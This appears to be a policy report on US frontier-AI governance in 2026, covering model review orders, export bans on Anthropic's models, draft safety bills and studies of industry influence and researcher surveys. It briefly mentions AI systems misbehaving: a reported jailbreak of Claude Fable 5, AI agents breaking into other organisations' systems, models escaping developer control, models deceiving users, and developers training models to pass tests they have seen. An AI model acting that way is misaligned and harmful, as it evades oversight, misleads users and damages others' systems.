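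The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. A narrower worry, which Lawfare considers more revealing, was that a voluntary review could become a licence that companies need in practice.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, compares this version with a leaked copy of the earlier one and finds no other major difference. Its author, who opposed the order, calls the outcome a win for officials who wanted safety checks and a significant loss for Sacks's side.

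This is one of the few federal decisions for which outsiders have texts from before and after a known attempt at persuasion. The callers probably won the 60 days, which matter to a company in a hurry to release, but they did not get rid of the review. The leaked text doesn't show whether officials had asked for 90 days expecting to give some of them up.

The order also changed which technical experts would do the work. According to Lawfare, the order placed the review in the national security establishment and passed over the civilian office that had run the government's tests until then. Security agencies may be better at judging whether a model can help an attacker. But the administration classified the details of the process, and according to the LessWrong post, most employees of AI laboratories cannot learn how it works because they have no security clearance.

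In the order, Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement and cited no statute that would support one. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking.

### Export rules and Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

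Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the law "a strained fit" for a chatbot. A model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to information is not a release of it. The department could instead have listed the models as controlled items, but the entry that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

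The ban apparently began with a report from Amazon that someone could jailbreak the model, or get around its safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government did not formally test the model before banning it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds competing ones. So a technical finding did lead the government to act, but it came from another company, and no independent body is known to have checked it first.

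Officials may have had reasons other than security. They had been in a dispute with Anthropic for almost a year over the limits it wanted on military use of Claude, and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Some observers therefore suspected that officials were acting more to punish Anthropic than out of caution. A real security concern and a grudge could both have played a part, and the government has published too little to tell how much each mattered.

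Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The Center for AI Policy had complained in 2024 that no official could stop a release. By 2026 officials had restricted models from two leading developers, though Congress had not passed a law for that purpose.

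### Why capture is too simple an explanation

Recent shifts in White House policy suggest that the AI industry does not fully control its regulator. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, describes companies that had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and were struggling with the change. Some even wished for Biden-style regulation. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration intervened company by company without spelling out its rules.

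The companies were also divided. Some technology leaders lobbied against the June order, while others had accepted invitations to its signing. Amazon supplied the complaint against Anthropic's model. Anthropic lost access to its customers but still argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a proper procedure.

The licences Stigler described kept newcomers out, but informal licensing in 2026 applied to two of the most established developers. This suggests that he was describing a different kind of licence, with published terms that an incumbent can meet and a newcomer cannot. When officials decide case by case, a company's best protection is to stay on good terms with them. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, at first for the public good and later perhaps to control speech.

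That kind of power encourages lobbying as well as coercion, because a phone call to the right person may settle a case, as with the cancelled ceremony. Sacks's calls are evidence of privileged access, though the June ban suggests that such access did not protect every company.

### A framework the public cannot read

The June order called for a framework for how developers give the government early access. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November they were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

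There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it has seen, and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. Those reasons don't justify keeping secret who must submit a model, who decides, how long the decision may take or whether a company can appeal.

Without a text, outsiders cannot compare drafts or look for a company's wording in them. Developers that go through the process must learn at least part of how it works, so they will be better placed than independent scientists to argue for changes. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system by late June. If so, the most powerful federal rule on frontier models is the hardest to trace to the people who wrote it.

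### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments agreed with Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) In early December, the White House's task force set deadlines for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

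The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor can start by reading a developer's safety policy and checking whether staff follow it. Judging whether the policy is good enough will be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had raised a similar concern about OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, saying that its most important requirements, including outside audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist".

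Still, the accord moved quickly on outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped a year earlier. The political situation had changed since then. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the government had proved willing to restrict models without a specific law. A company that has seen officials take a rival's product off the market may not feel free to refuse a voluntary commitment.

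### The bill Anthropic wrote

In October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it put proposals the company had promoted since June into legal form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, the government could stop a dangerous model in four steps.

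1. An evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.
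3. The department asks a federal court to block the model and makes its own detailed case.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator.

The government could block a model only if it might imminently kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reports. If an evaluator found that a model was about to help criminals shut down a hospital network, likely injuring 30 people and causing $400 million in losses, the government could not block it.

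*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Evaluators could have certified themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that a court deciding whether to ban a model would have had to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so tightening the rules would have required another act of Congress.

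Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research are better than those in the leading bill in Congress.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered criticism of the company's draft bill in a post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the post with objections. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to know what the company's ideas might look like as a bill, and that the damage threshold came from California law. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, though courts should be able to act fast in an emergency. He also promised new wording on preemption, the overriding of state law, to clarify the states' role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

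Cimino's point about the threshold is fair, because the leading bill in Congress at the time used the same figures. His argument about abuse is also stronger than it would have been before June. Mowshowitz replies that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so officials should be able to stop a model and defend the decision in court afterwards. A temporary order that expires unless a judge confirms it could reconcile the two positions.

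Hashim thinks the company's business interests won out over its concern for safety. He also thinks the company wanted protection after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. A wish for protection fits the clause on courts well, since a judge who did not have to defer to officials might have stopped the June ban, but it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

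Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language in its AI safety bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic.

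A week later Amodei conceded that the preemption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the document as a complete bill. He said the company would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself. He also said federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states may exceed. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, prints a translation of his post.

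Critics changed Anthropic's public position after the draft leaked. If the draft had stayed confidential, legislators would have heard Anthropic's case for it and might not have heard any objections. A revised text would be stronger evidence of the change than a post.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three frontier AI proposals of their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

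| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | None | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Evaluators that certify themselves | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| How the government stops a model | Asks a court | Blocks it | Withholds approval | Blocks it |
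| Stricter state laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The origins of the FRONTIER bill are the best documented. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Anthropic's technical disclosure, rather than any request for legislation, thus helped produce the bill.

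Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill they introduced in July covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). It defined catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, which Anthropic later used too (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

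Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, objected that the July bill would override state laws at once and with no end date, even though the bill's market for private auditors would take years to set up, and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Trahan's revised version met both objections by letting stronger state laws stand and giving the government power to block models. Obernolte, who had wanted to override state laws, is not a sponsor of the new version. His absence, the summer's break-ins and the Democrats' election victory in November could each explain the changes just as well as the group's criticism does.

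Sponsors have said a little about who advised them. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving FRONTIER between June and July. He did not name them or say what they had changed. Adam Schiff, the senator behind MONITOR, wrote that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. His bill goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

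The federal bill most clearly linked to technical experts is a smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill "responds directly" to Pacing the Frontier, a statement signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories worked for the companies that the bill would monitor, and some ran them, so credit for the bill doesn't belong to scientists or executives alone.

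SAFE AI would go much further on the same subject. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and a full discussion draft soon afterwards. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The limits CAISI could set resemble what the 1,300 employees wanted, but that does not show that the sponsors took the idea from them.

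CAISI would gain the most from SAFE AI. It now tests models by agreement, and the June order bypassed it, but under SAFE AI it would help decide how companies develop models. Its staff would need enough skill to question a developer's account of its own research, and enough protection from the White House to act on their findings.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill, and SAFE AI has only one Republican sponsor. Even if it passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Commerce Department would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, so for more than a year officials could legally stop a release without having standards for judging it.

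## Do companies gain influence by supplying the evidence?

Federal agencies also ask the public for advice on AI, and the written comments they receive are much easier to study than phone calls or unpublished frameworks. Companies cite less evidence in these comments than universities, civil society groups and government bodies do, so they do not seem to be winning arguments by supplying more research. They may still have more influence, since a study of other American regulations found that businesses changed final rules when other commenters did not. AI policy experts worry more about the information companies withhold than about what they submit.

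### How information could capture a regulator

Information capture is influence that a group gains by supplying more technical information, or more complex information, than a regulator or rival groups can handle. The law professor Wendy Wagner described it in 2010, starting from how American agencies normally make binding rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, then must consider them and respond to the significant ones, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). Commenters can later use the data and studies they put on record to challenge the rule in court.

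A company with many engineers and lawyers can therefore submit hundreds of pages that officials are afraid to ignore. A small charity cannot check all the claims, so it drops out of the argument over details, and officials hear mostly from the company. The company can gain this influence without lying. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study of American limits on toxic air pollution, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) warned that a rule can become so technical that groups with fewer resources cannot in practice take part. They added that agencies may also negotiate with interest groups before proposing a rule and after finishing it, when the legal requirements for equal access do not apply.

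### 2,664 comments on AI

If AI companies use this tactic, their comments should contain more technical evidence than comments from others. Sarah Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026. They searched the government's official journal for dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They kept 40, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

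The dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They also dropped near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other type of commenter.

The researchers then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out every sentence that cited a source, along with the link, footnote or reference. To check the results, they marked up 101 comments by hand. About 82 percent of the citing sentences that the model returned were correct, and it found 90 percent of those the researchers had marked. For links and references, both figures were close to 80 percent. These errors probably affect all commenters about equally, unless some use citation formats that the model identifies less accurately.

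The final count was 26,540 citations. Just over half were to websites, a fifth to research articles and slightly fewer to government sources. The rest were to laws and court cases.

### Four citations or ten?

Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare comments of equal length. It also took into account that some organisations comment repeatedly and that some dockets invite more citations than others. For a typical organisation and docket, its estimate works out as:

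expected citations = 4.01 × *r* × (*L* / *L*₀)^1.26

Here *L* is the length of the comment in words, *L*₀ is a typical length, and *r* depends on who wrote it.

| Commenter | *r*, with margin of error | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
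| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |

A business comment of typical length has about 4 citations, and a university comment of the same length has about 9.6 (4.01 × 2.40). Doubling a comment's length also multiplies its citations by about 2.4 (2^1.26), so a company would have to write twice as much as a university to cite as many sources. The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four clearly cite more than businesses do.

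The gap between universities and businesses is widest for research articles. A second regression, which separates the types of evidence, estimates that a typical business comment cites 0.25 research articles. The university rate is 7.84 times as high in the paper's text and an appendix table, but 8.16 times as high in a chart. Either ratio gives about two articles per university comment, and the discrepancy is much smaller than the chart's margin of error, which runs from 4.6 to 14.6. The appendix table also lists 26 dockets instead of 40, perhaps because the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

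Trade associations cite research about as rarely as businesses do, but they cite laws and court cases at 3.3 times the business rate and government sources at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case. An official who reads both gets more evidence from the industry than you would expect from the figure for businesses alone.

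### What a citation count misses

Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results make it unlikely that companies are overwhelming officials with published research, but are weaker evidence against the broader theory, because a company's main advantage is information that nobody else has. A developer that submits test results from an unreleased model may cite no research because none exists yet.

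The regression also compares comments of equal length, so it would not detect a company that overwhelmed officials by writing far more than everyone else. Some of that extra text might be in the reports and articles that commenters attached as supporting material, which the researchers left out. But only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and many of the extra files were duplicates, so the omission probably made little difference.

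The researchers also could not test how officials used the evidence, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation. Citation counts alone cannot show whether evidence influenced a decision. Suppose a company cites four sources and asks an agency to drop a safety test, while a university cites ten and asks the agency to keep it. If the agency drops the test, the company has won despite citing fewer than half as many sources, and if the agency keeps it, it may have intended to do so all along.

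Tran and colleagues also use citations to assign Pielke's roles. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers, because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates. This goes beyond their data, as they partly acknowledge. They did not record which policies each comment supported, and a campaign group can cite court rulings, official statistics and journal articles to argue for a single option.

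### Citing their own work

A company might instead gain influence by citing its own research heavily. Tran and colleagues expected to find this because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that the food industry cited its own evidence more often than other commenters did. They did not find the same pattern among AI companies. About half of business comments cited the company's own work at least once, but no type of commenter differed reliably from another after correction for multiple comparisons.

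Of 779 commenters, the 38 who cited themselves most produced 55 percent of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Thirteen of them were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. The researchers could trace who wrote a journal article more easily than who wrote a web page, so they may have missed more self-citations by businesses, which rely mostly on websites.

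In their discussion, Tran and colleagues write that businesses cite their own research most often, but their table contradicts this. Universities had written 40 percent of the research works they cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, they relied more on preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Preprints made up 75 of their 117 citations to their own work (64 percent), compared with 39 percent for universities. An official who relies on a company's preprint has to judge it without a reviewer's help, but 75 citations are too few to show a general strategy.

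Preprints made up 42 percent of research citations, and no type of commenter cited them at a reliably different rate. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, 401 of which later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. AI research moves quickly, so officials who refused to read preprints would often rely on old evidence.

### What 17 policy experts said

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts how companies gain influence. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. They also spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer and four experts on the EU and Britain. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each one a list of possible channels of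 influence and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering officials towards some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers and universities | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to prominent or technical people | 7 |
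| Media capture: influence over journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction: deliberately slowing the process | 1 |

Experts described companies withholding or selecting information in nine interviews, but raised information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, in only one. Their examples of withholding included OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies that kept their training data secret. Withholding could also help explain why company comments cite so few sources, though companies may just expect officials to trust their experience.

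Companies can also use real expertise to narrow a debate. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with staff from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former government specialists in cybercrime. Their testimony mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Legislators without their own technical staff would struggle to tell the two apart.

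The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how often it works. The list may have prompted some answers, and company employees might have described their own methods differently. The interviews predate Leading the Future, so donations might rank higher today.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none than that it would lead to rules meant to keep out competitors. Only three interviewees discussed the second possibility. These experts mostly expected AI companies to resist regulation, unlike the incumbents Stigler described, who wanted it.

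### 249 instances in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in news coverage. They drew up a list of 27 patterns, including lobbying, movement between government and company jobs, and exaggerated claims about technology. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked 249 instances of these patterns. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the breaking or bending of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The most frequent argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

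The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 at random from a collection colleagues had shared in a private forum, made up of articles chosen because they concerned regulation and industry attempts to shape the debate. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 forum articles (40 percent) and 2 of the 75 Reuters articles (3 percent), or 12 percent of the total. With 50 articles from each source and the same rates, the total would have been 21 percent. Neither 12 nor 21 percent is an estimate of how common lobbying is. Reporters can easily cover lawsuits and summits, but they seldom learn what a company told an official in private.

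Marking the patterns also took a lot of judgement. Before they discussed their choices, the two readers had marked exactly the same patterns in 21 articles and had no patterns in common in 35. They then talked through their disagreements and dropped the instances they could not agree on.

Birhane and colleagues also count a company that lobbies and loses the same as one that wins, so an instance need not involve capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. They do not claim that any of the patterns changed a rule. Their list is most useful for showing investigators what to look for, especially companies' disregard for existing laws, which studies of lobbying tend to miss.

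### When comments change rules

General research on American regulation comes closer to measuring influence because there are many finished rules to examine. Early studies found little sign that businesses had a special advantage. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, then analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on the content of final rules. This influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose.

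These results may not carry over fully to AI. In a separate study of 40 rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence. Congress pays a lot of attention to AI, so companies might have less influence over AI rules than over rules that few legislators pay attention to.

Commenters' success also varies with the kind of change they request. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for substantive changes.

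An agency may also discuss a comment at length without acting on it. Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to make a rule easier to defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

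Some commenters seem to be preparing for court too. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised groups sent enormous comments, apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overstate the company's influence. The other third of Love's citations did come with a change, but the agency may already have planned it.

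In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, also summarised by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, though they may remember themselves as more open to evidence than they were. Their answer suggests why a company with four citations might have more influence than a university with ten. Officials could find the university's papers themselves, but the company may have the only measurements of how its model behaves.

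Companies can also make their case in private. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, counted who attended meetings at the White House office that reviews draft rules. Industry supplied 65 percent of the participants and public interest groups 12 percent. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change. Lobbyists may choose to discuss the rules that are easiest to change, so the meetings did not necessarily cause the whole difference.

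Agencies sometimes skip public comment. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program cites a count in which the Trump administration skipped it for about 31 percent of its final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025.

### What a better study would compare

The best evidence that companies influence final rules concerns the comments they submit, though it comes from older rules outside AI. For private meetings, the evidence is only a correlation. The evidence that companies shape AI policy by setting the agenda or withholding information is mostly expert opinion, although experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel.

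A better study would trace individual requests through to the final rule instead of counting citations or comments. The details of rules change a great deal, and Andrew Leahey reports in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* that only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. Researchers would also record what evidence came with each request and whether officials could have got it elsewhere. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, does part of this by checking whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it wanted.

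Researchers would then need to compare similar requests. In a hypothetical case, companies ask an agency for 100 changes and get 40, while universities ask for 50 and get 10. The companies succeed 40 percent of the time and the universities 20 percent. But half of the companies' requests are for clearer wording, and the agency grants 30 of those 50. It grants 10 of their 50 substantive requests, or 20 percent, the same rate as for the universities, whose requests are all substantive. The companies' overall rate is higher only because they also ask for clearer wording, which the agency grants more often.

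The study would also have to begin before the agency published its proposal, because a company that has already persuaded officials to leave something out does not need to comment on it. Dated internal drafts could show what officials intended before each meeting.

The EU's Code of Practice would be a good first case to study, because its drafts are public and companies' written requests are available for some clauses. Researchers could check whether requests backed by evidence succeeded more often than similar requests without it. But without minutes of the companies' private workshops, they might still miss the most important conversations.

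## Do AI scientists agree, and are they independent of the companies?

Most AI researchers want some regulation, but they disagree about which dangers matter most and whether today's methods will lead to human-level AI. Most who answer surveys work at universities, so no AI company pays their salaries. But companies own the newest models, and outsiders can study them closely only on terms they accept.

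### What the surveys asked

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. It appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, which is the paper's 7.6 percent response rate, and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. Roughly three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

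So few people replied that answers from the rest could have changed any of the results. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that those who answered are unlikely to be typical. Their survey is still better evidence of what scientists think than an open letter, because only people who agree with an open letter sign it.

They also summarise three smaller surveys from 2025, by Luye Bao and colleagues, the Pew Research Center, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The AAAI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

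| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |
| Pew | 1,013 AI experts | Like the public, they wanted more regulation |
| AAAI | 475 members | 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly |

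Bao and colleagues also had a response rate of only about 8 percent.

### How severe are the risks?

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, only 3.4 percent named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. More people named malicious use (10.6 percent), other misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or job losses (7.1 percent). They call the low figure a corrective to AI safety research, which they say concentrates on distant and speculative dangers.

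The answers don't fully support that conclusion. A scientist who thinks AI has a small chance of causing extinction and is certain to cause fraud might reasonably name fraud. The researchers also put worries related to existential risk into separate categories. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want, accounted for 4 percent of answers, advanced AI for 2 percent and human disempowerment for 1 percent. Together with existential risk, these make up 10.4 percent, almost as much as malicious use, though the total may be lower because one answer could count in up to three categories.

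An older survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, instead asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent across 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger figures. A typical researcher can therefore think extinction unlikely and worry more about something else, but still give it a probability that would be unacceptable for a plane crash.

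*Views on AI Existential Risk* also asked a similar question of people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. The comparison is rough, because they had chosen to attend and answered more than two years later. But it suggests how much the choice of participants would matter at a small meeting like the one Chehadé proposes.

Researchers also disagree about where the technology is going. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed). In the AAAI survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce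 AGI. Both surveys predate the rapid advances of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

### Facts and values

More evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers will eventually learn whether models keep improving as they get larger, and better tests could show how often a model deceives its users.

Other disagreements would continue even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Suppose two scientists agree that a testing rule would cut the yearly chance of a major accident from 2 percent to 1 percent and delay each new model by six months. One supports the rule, but the other opposes it because a new model might speed up medical research. Neither has made a scientific mistake. They disagree about how much delay the lower risk justifies, and no experiment could settle that.

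AI researchers often differ from the public in their views on AI. In a survey of researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9 percent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a 2023 survey of the British public. The researchers were also less concerned than the public that AI systems should be able to explain their decisions.

Researchers and the public also differ on whether anyone should build AI that has experiences of its own, such as pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) scored answers from about 250 AI researchers and 360 members of the public on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The researchers averaged −0.53 on whether governments should discourage such systems, while the public averaged 0.30. Although the researchers favoured developers adopting safeguards immediately (0.79), they were split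 on whether governments should regulate now (−0.09). They clearly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate (−1.17).

### Where majorities agree

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and describes broad support among AI experts for regulation and safety measures. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about more specific positions.

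| Position | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Regulators should consider how AI affects different groups | Almost all |
| People who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects | About two-thirds |
| Companies should need permission, or offer an opt-out, to train models on public text and images | More than 65% |
| The technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities | A majority |
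| Advanced models should be open source | Most |

A conference of scientists could cite these results to support tighter rules on training data or on responsibility for harm. California's SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, so most researchers may want stricter rules on harm than legislators passed, although "responsible" does not necessarily mean legally liable.

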